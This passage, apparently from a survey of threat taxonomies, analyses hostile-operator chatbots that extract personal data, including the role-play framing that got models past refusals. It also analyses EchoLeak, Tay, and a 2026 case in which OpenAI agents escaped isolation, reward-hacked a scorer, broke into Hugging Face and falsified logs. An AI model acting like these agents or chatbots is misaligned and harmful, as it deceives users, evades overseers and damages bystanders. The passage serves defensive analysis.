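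The most recent update in the release notes, dated 18 August 2026, covers relationships between teenagers and assistants, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what a model can do. The notes mention no change to the order of authority. Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model reliably follows it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI cautioned that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published in March 2026, presented tests to measure how well the models followed it.

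### Operators in Anthropic's constitution

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the January 2026 constitution covers how Claude should balance helpfulness to Anthropic, operators and end users. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, for example on jailbreaks or tool connections, but these should never conflict with the constitution.

Naming the operator separately lets us ask what the operator intended and whether the user agreed to it. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary, discusses an operator who tells Claude to speak only in formal English and a user who then writes in French. The operator might have cared about the formality, the language or both, so the commentary advises stating in the instruction whether it still holds when a user asks for another language. It also considers a customer who spends a long time asking a company's assistant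 unrelated programming questions. The commentary would mostly have Claude help, because the company could have prohibited this and chose not to.

Neither operator is doing anything wrong. Most conflicts between operators and users are probably like this, which is a good reason for models to give operators the benefit of the doubt, though doing so also helps an operator who is hiding something.

### Chatbots designed to extract personal information

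Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether an operator could exploit users with a system prompt alone. In their threat model, the attacker is the chatbot's maker, who instructs an existing language model to collect personal information during ordinary conversation.

The team wrote four system prompts and ran each on three open models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 70 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. This gave 12 chatbots. The experiment proceeded as follows:

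1. The researchers recruited 600 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and told them only that the study was about their experience of a chatbot.
2. They assigned each person at random to one chatbot. People could talk about anything they liked.
3. Participants then answered questions about trust, privacy and whether they had given false information.
4. Finally, the researchers explained the real purpose and offered participants the chance to withdraw their data.

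The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout. This left 502 participants, with 40 to 45 for each chatbot. A separate language model searched the conversations for 103 categories of personal information, and its results agreed closely with one author's coding of 60 conversations.

| System prompt | What the chatbot had to do | Personal information obtained | Share of 40 confirmed cases of false information |
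|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat as usual | Least | 7.5% |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal information in every exchange | Most, about the same as user-benefit | 40% |
| User-benefit | Answer the user's request, then ask | Most, about the same as direct | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | Answer and ask, while offering sympathy, stories about other people and assurances of confidentiality | More than benign, less than the other two | 10% |

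The differences in how much information the versions obtained were all statistically significant (p < 0.001), except the one between the direct and user-benefit versions. Zhan and colleagues consider the reciprocal version the most effective, although it obtained less than the other two malicious versions. People trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and were no more likely to report giving it false information. None of them reported discomfort with it, while discomfort appeared in 33.6 per cent of conversations with the direct version. One participant said the direct version felt like an interrogation.

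People told the benign chatbot less partly because it rarely asked for information. A second comparison addresses this. Before the chat, the researchers gave some people a form requesting personal details in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24 per cent gave any, compared with more than 90 per cent of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. But a form is easy to skip, so this comparison still does not isolate the effect of the sympathetic manner.

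The totals also include false information, so the direct version may have collected more details than the reciprocal one but fewer true ones. To check participants' reports of whether they had lied, the researchers compared some of the details with Prolific's records. The reports were true in 57 of the 61 cases they could verify.

Participants talked to a chatbot on a university's server as part of a paid study, which may have made them more trusting than they would be with an unknown application. They most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often disclosed sensitive details such as health or income. But the attack needed very little skill. The three models refused when the researchers told them to ask users for personal information, but complied once the prompt gave them a role such as "investigator" or "detective" and described the task as building a profile.

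Model size also affected the results. The largest model obtained the most information, although people felt that it asked for too much. The Mistral model often asked for details in the first two or three exchanges and then stopped pursuing its hidden task. Before the main experiment, the team found that the models answered artificial messages much as GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, did. This suggests that the prompts would have worked on GPT-4o at the time, but newer models may respond differently.

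In the shopping-assistant experiment by Jiang and colleagues, human readers judged only the finished answers, whereas Zhan and colleagues measured how users responded. In some conversations, people also revealed details about friends or relatives, who had never agreed to talk to the chatbot.

### Custom assistants in public stores

Anyone could repeat this outside a laboratory by publishing a chatbot in a public store. OpenAI's GPT Store lists "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that outside developers customise with their own instructions and sometimes connect to other services. Zhan and colleagues put their number at more than three million. The developer of a GPT is an operator, even if that developer is an individual who built it in an afternoon.

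*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues) collected 755,297 GPTs from the store over eight months, along with 28,464 conversation flows. The team used a language model to score the GPTs and people to review the results, and identified 2,051 misused GPTs in ten forbidden scenarios. That is about 0.27 per cent of the collection, but it is a poor estimate of how common misuse is, because there were too few conversations to cover most of the GPTs. A GPT that behaves badly only in conversation might have an innocent description.

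*GPTracker* counts a GPT as misused if it falls into a forbidden category. That could include both a GPT that helps its users deceive other people and one that deceives its own users. A store can remove either one without deciding whom it harms, but a person choosing an assistant would want to know the difference, because only the second endangers them.

Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, analysed 5,286 GPTs that send information to outside services. They found 44,102 parameters, or about eight per GPT. Each parameter is a field that the GPT can fill in when it contacts a service. The user sees only the conversation and may not know which parts of it leave ChatGPT or who receives them. A field alone is not evidence of an attack, since a travel assistant has to send a destination and a date to find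 a flight.

OpenAI has changed its rules to act against one group of operators. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that the company urgently banned GPTs designed for romantic relationships to keep the store from becoming a venue for explicit chat. A search for "girlfriend" still returned several chatbots with that label. These clearly broke the store's rules, but it is less clear who the victim was. Someone who searched for an AI girlfriend and found one got what was advertised. If the chatbot then used the relationship to collect personal information, as the reciprocal version did in the experiment, the user would be the victim of a different and more serious offence, which the label in the search results would not reveal.

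### Is a hostile operator a problem for adversarial machine learning?

There is a good case that misconduct by operators falls outside adversarial machine learning. The field studies ways to make a system fail, and a chatbot that follows its operator's instructions has not failed in the technical sense. Fraud, deceptive selling and secret data collection are old problems with their own laws and regulators. The usual remedies, such as contracts, audits, store reviews and fines, apply to the operator, not the model. Better machine learning would not necessarily help. In an e-mail assistant, for example, the software firm's code fetches each e-mail before the model reads it. The firm can save copies on its own server, and no rule in the Model Spec or the constitution can affect code that runs outside the model.

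This argument is convincing for the copied mail but less so for the chatbots in the experiment. To make the models question people, Zhan and colleagues had to find a prompt that got around the models' safety training, which is an attack on a machine learning system by any of the usual definitions. The attack differs from a familiar jailbreak only in that the operator wrote it and its target was the person talking to the chatbot. In the notation M(s, u, d), a researcher can put hostile instructions in s, hold u and d fixed, and measure how often the model carries them out. AI developers can use the results to train models that refuse more reliably.

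Calling the problem misuse also lets the AI developer decide what counts as misuse, as NIST's 2025 definition does. Consumer law starts from the customer's point of view, but it usually applies after somebody has noticed the harm, and the people who talked to the reciprocal chatbot had noticed very little.

A threat model for users would start with the operator's hidden control over prompts and answers. It would include some defences that an operator has no reason to build. Zhan and colleagues suggest context-aware software that warns people when they are about to reveal personal details, or stops them. This software would have to run on the user's side, like the protective technologies that Kulynych and colleagues proposed in 2018 for people affected by other companies' systems. Because users have limited time and attention to judge every question, Zhan and colleagues also call for measures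 aimed at developers.

The two views lead to different kinds of work, and an employee with a hostile mail assistant would need both kinds. Testing the model could show whether it follows instructions to question her about her private life. Somebody would have to inspect the firm's servers to find out whether the firm keeps copies of her mail.

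## Which attacks do the newer frameworks still fail to place?

Three documented incidents, from 2016, 2025 and 2026, show how well the old and new categories work in practice. The newer frameworks handle a hostile message from outside well, but they work less well when the attackers are users, and least well when there is no outside attacker.

| Incident | Axes of 2006 | NIST, 2025 | OWASP | Main difficulty |
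|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users teach Microsoft's Tay abusive language, 2016 | Causative; integrity or availability | Poisoning, in the chapter on predictive systems | Poisoning, in the language model list | Each attacker is a user in one conversation and an outsider in the others |
| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Exploratory; no matching violation | Indirect prompt injection; privacy compromise | Agent goal hijack, in the agentic list | Part of the problem lies in ordinary software |
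| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 2026 | An intrusion, with no attack on a learner | Out of scope | Rogue agents, in the agentic list | No outside party directed it |

### Tay's users

Users taught Tay abusive language through its conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline after less than 24 hours.

The users' influence on Tay was causative under the 2006 axes, because their messages changed what it learned. The security violation is harder to classify. Tay did become unusable, as in an availability attack, but only because Microsoft withdrew it, which may not have been what the users wanted. Abusive messages entering the training data loosely fit the definition of an integrity attack, in which a system accepts a malicious input as normal, although an insulting tweet is not a wrong label.

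Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first example of a real-world poisoning attack. They discuss it under predictive systems, although Tay generated text. They define an integrity violation as making a system misperform against its intended objectives, which is broader than the 2006 definition and fits Tay better. Their list of attacker capabilities fits less well because it separates query access from training data control, while a single tweet to Tay could both draw a reply and become training material. If Tay repeated an insult because a user had just asked it to, that was a direct prompting attack. It was poisoning only if the exchange changed Tay's later replies.

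The distinction between a primary user and a third party also fails when one person fills both roles. Someone who tweeted at Tay was the primary user of that conversation, but became a third party when Tay later insulted somebody else, since their words had affected a stranger's conversation.

Vassilev and colleagues group Tay with two other poisoning incidents. In one, attackers sent millions of e-mails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the other, someone submitted altered ransomware samples to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify that type of ransomware. The attackers were chatbot users, e-mail senders and contributors to a shared database. All three systems kept learning from new data, so the shared category correctly identifies their weakness, but the remedies differ. Microsoft could have limited how much any one account taught Tay, while a mail provider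 has less control over strangers who can keep changing their addresses.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an outsider use hidden instructions to make the assistant leak private data. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, calls it a "zero-click" vulnerability, meaning that the attack works without the victim clicking on anything.

The newer schemes place EchoLeak well. OWASP (2025) gives it as the example of agent goal hijack, the first entry in its agentic list. In NIST's terms, the attacker uses resource control to carry out an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy. EchoLeak is hard to place on the 2006 axes for the same reason as the stranger's e-mail about Thursday's meeting, which is that the assistant has not mislabelled anything.

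Leaks like EchoLeak are still hard to place because they combine a weakness in the model with an ordinary software flaw. The model has to follow an outsider's text, and the application has to give the data a way out. The operator can close that way out without changing the model. NIST leaves ordinary software flaws to other taxonomies, and EchoLeak is also listed in the standard public catalogue of such flaws, as CVE-2025-32711. A company that followed this division strictly would classify the two parts of one leak separately and then have to connect them.

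NIST's categories also do not distinguish attacks by what the victim has to do. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a model tried to coax out its user's name, and it falls under the same headings as EchoLeak. Staff training might help against the persuasive chatbot, but it would do little against EchoLeak, which requires no action from the employee.

OWASP presents EchoLeak among the incidents that shaped the list, but an entry for a vulnerability shows only that an attack was possible. EchoLeak is therefore more useful for assessing the categories than for estimating how often such attacks happen.

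### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes these as actions "that no human directed".

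METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack independently with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

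In the vocabulary of Barreno and colleagues, the break-in at Hugging Face was an intrusion, not an attack on a learning system. But the agents broke in as part of something close to a classical attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their tests, so that they could get a pass on tasks that were often impossible. This is much like a spammer trying to get a filter to label a bad message as good. On the 2006 axes, it is an exploratory integrity attack, with the agents as the adversary and OpenAI as the owner of the classifier. The match is imperfect because the check the agents were trying to fool did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The axes also have no position for a bystander, which is what Hugging Face was.

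OpenAI found that a training run which contributed to the research model had increasingly rewarded complicated forms of cheating, and that this may have helped cause similar behaviour in the tests. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions, so the model's behaviour was part of the training data. Calling this "poisoning" would be misleading, because the term implies that somebody set out to corrupt the training.

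NIST's 2025 taxonomy does not cover the incident. It excludes failures that arise from design flaws without an adversary, which rules out the agents' departure from their task. It also excludes attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, which rules out the break-in. The index lists "misaligned outputs", but the entry refers to the results of an outsider's prompt injection. Misuse enablement comes closer, since the agents got around restrictions that OpenAI had imposed, but its definition is about an attacker who wants to get something out of a model protected by defences such as system prompts and safety training.

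The most suitable entry is "rogue agents", in OWASP's agentic list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. Fidelis Security's summary is broader and covers any agent that drifts outside its intended scope, whether because of a compromise or on its own. The broader version fits better, because malice is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, METR found that agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Some also falsified parts of the records of their actions, although METR found only small-scale tests of this.

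### Who was the adversary?

A scheme that requires an adversary has three candidates in this case:

| Adversary | Reason for the choice | Problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its agents carried out the break-in and noted that it was out of scope | OpenAI trained the model and chose its tasks and safeguards |
| OpenAI | It built and ran the agents, without safeguards that it used elsewhere | Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack |
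| Nobody | No person directed it | The agents pursued a goal and worked around obstacles, unlike an ordinary fault |

There is a good deal of evidence that OpenAI was responsible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests, and estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had already seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. In a later experiment, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt.

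All of this supports a finding of inadequate care, which is different from an attack. The British code of 2025 allows for that difference because it assigns duties without first identifying an adversary. Under the code, OpenAI would be both developer and system operator, and Hugging Face would be an affected entity. The 2019 catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues also had a suitable category, "reward hacking", which it listed as an unintended failure. OpenAI uses the same term for agents that complete a task in an unintended way to get a higher reward. But that category describes the agent's fault and has no role for the company whose servers the agent enters.

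For Hugging Face's security team, the agents were in practice an adversary, whatever anyone had intended. A regulator would be more interested in OpenAI's precautions. The two can classify the same event differently, as long as neither assumes that its classification also answers the other's question.

### One party in several roles

Frameworks that name roles usually describe each role as if a different party held it, but an employee can be both a user and a content author. Suppose an employee cannot open the company's salary file, but a colleague in the personnel department can. She sends him an e-mail with hidden instructions, and his AI assistant replies with the file. She is a registered user of the product, and a filter that distrusts only outside mail would let her message through because it comes from inside the company.

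NIST's definitions handle this case if "primary user" means the person whose request the assistant is carrying out, but they fail if an analyst takes it to mean anyone with an account. Analysts therefore have to assign roles separately for each request. When the colleague asks for a summary of his mail, he is the user and she is a third party, but she becomes the user when she asks her own assistant a question.

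Shared documents make this harder. If the employee asks her assistant to summarise a report that she and her colleague both edited, some of the text is her own. The assistant would still be unwise to treat her paragraphs as instructions, because the fact that she wrote them does not show that she means them as orders now. She may have written them months ago or copied them from somewhere else.

OpenAI held even more roles in the Hugging Face incident, where it supplied the models, ran the test, used the results and was one of the victims. When different organisations hold these roles, each has some reason to check the others, as when an AI developer enforces rules on an operator. Here the outside check depended on OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, agreed on the questions with METR, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment apart from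 free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

### Text of unknown authorship

The definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection depend on knowing who wrote the hostile text, which becomes difficult once agents pass text to one another. If a supplier's agent summarises a web page for the employee's assistant, the assistant receives a stranger's idea in the agent's words. A digital signature, such as the ones Jiang and colleagues proposed, can prove that the summary came from the supplier's agent, but not where the agent got an instruction that the summary contains.

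The July incident shows how this can go wrong even without a hostile author. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent, often through other agents. METR thinks the agents may have taken such assignments as instructions. OpenAI describes one agent that had stopped because it doubted that an action was permitted. A second agent, which had no authority to approve the action, told it to go ahead, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation.

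These messages look like indirect prompt injections under NIST's definition, because they came from a source other than the model's user and reached each model through a resource it read while working. But the senders were other agents that the same company had given similar tests. OWASP's entry on insecure communication between agents covers the channel better, though it doesn't settle whether the sender was an attacker, a victim of an attack, or a cooperating agent that made a bad suggestion.

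One cautious solution is to give any text the trust level of its least trusted contributor. Let a₁, …, aₙ be everyone whose text or processing contributed to a message m, and let τ(a) be the level of trust in each:

τ(m) = min(τ(a₁), …, τ(aₙ))

An unknown contributor gets the lowest level. If the employee has level 3, the supplier's agent level 2 and an anonymous web page level 0, a summary based on all three has level 0. The application can let the assistant quote the summary but block any mail that the summary's content prompts it to send.

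This rule is safe as long as the list of contributors is complete, but it creates a lot of manual work. Suppose one source in ten is anonymous and an agent draws on ten independent sources for each summary. The chance that none is anonymous is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so about 65 per cent of summaries would fall to the lowest level. Employees would soon be approving most actions by hand. The operator could raise the level after a person has checked the text, but then has to trust that person to check carefully.

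The records may also be unreliable. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts contained some falsified entries. A system that relies on agents to report where their information came from could also receive false reports, so the software around the agents would have to record the sources instead.

### Has naming the parties improved defence?

No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the security of organisations using a role-based framework with that of organisations using a list of capabilities. No public incident dataset appears to record the attacker's role consistently enough to show whether any type of attack has become rarer. The practitioner surveys discussed earlier covered awareness, access and tools, but did not test whether naming the parties improved anyone's defences.

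OWASP reports that hundreds of experts helped shape its agentic list. Their involvement is evidence that practitioners found the categories useful to discuss, but it does not show that the list prevents attacks. MITRE's case studies record an actor and a target, but because they cover only notable cases, they cannot be used to estimate how often attacks occur.

Training and testing provide some indirect evidence. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues made a model more resistant to attack by training it to rank messages by source. The result supports using source labels inside a model but provides little evidence about how a security team should classify threats. Several of the benchmarks that Vassilev and colleagues list measure whether a user can prompt a model into harmful behaviour, while another, AgentDojo, measures whether data from outside tools can hijack an agent. Researchers can therefore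 test resistance to the two kinds of attacker separately, so a good result on one need not hide a bad result on the other. Vassilev and colleagues do not describe any of these benchmarks as a test of a hostile operator.

After the July incident, OpenAI began building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. This remedy relies on roles, because a model has to judge whether the sender is entitled to give the order. OpenAI gave no results for these exercises in its August account.

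Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether listing the parties involved helps security teams find and fix weaknesses. They could give two groups of teams the same description of a mail assistant and the same list of capabilities, and give the second group a list of parties as well. They could then count how many planted weaknesses each group found and how many of its proposed fixes worked. The result would depend on which weaknesses they planted, since the second group would have an advantage in finding one that involved a dishonest software firm, but neither group might have an advantage in finding an altered training example.

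### The case for capabilities after July 2026

The Hugging Face incident is one of the best arguments for sorting threats by capability. OpenAI did not need to decide whether a model could be an adversary in order to ask what a program inside the test environment could reach. That question would have covered a malicious employee, a corrupted model and a model that cheats. Much of OpenAI's response, including stronger isolation and tighter limits on internet access, restricts what a program can reach. Vassilev and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2025 that models be treated as untrusted components.

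Hugging Face's response also supports the argument, because it successfully cut off the attacker's access without knowing who the attacker was. METR reports that the company locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in.

A list of capabilities depends on how the analyst divides up the attackers. OpenAI had planned for agents that worked alone. Once the agents could communicate, they shared discoveries and divided the work, and METR believes that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. An analyst could add "can communicate with other agents" to the list, but only after recognizing the other agents as parties that might cooperate.

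Locking the agents out also protected only Hugging Face's own servers, because only the operator could switch the agents off. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks again, and the tests continued until OpenAI began to stop them on 19 July.
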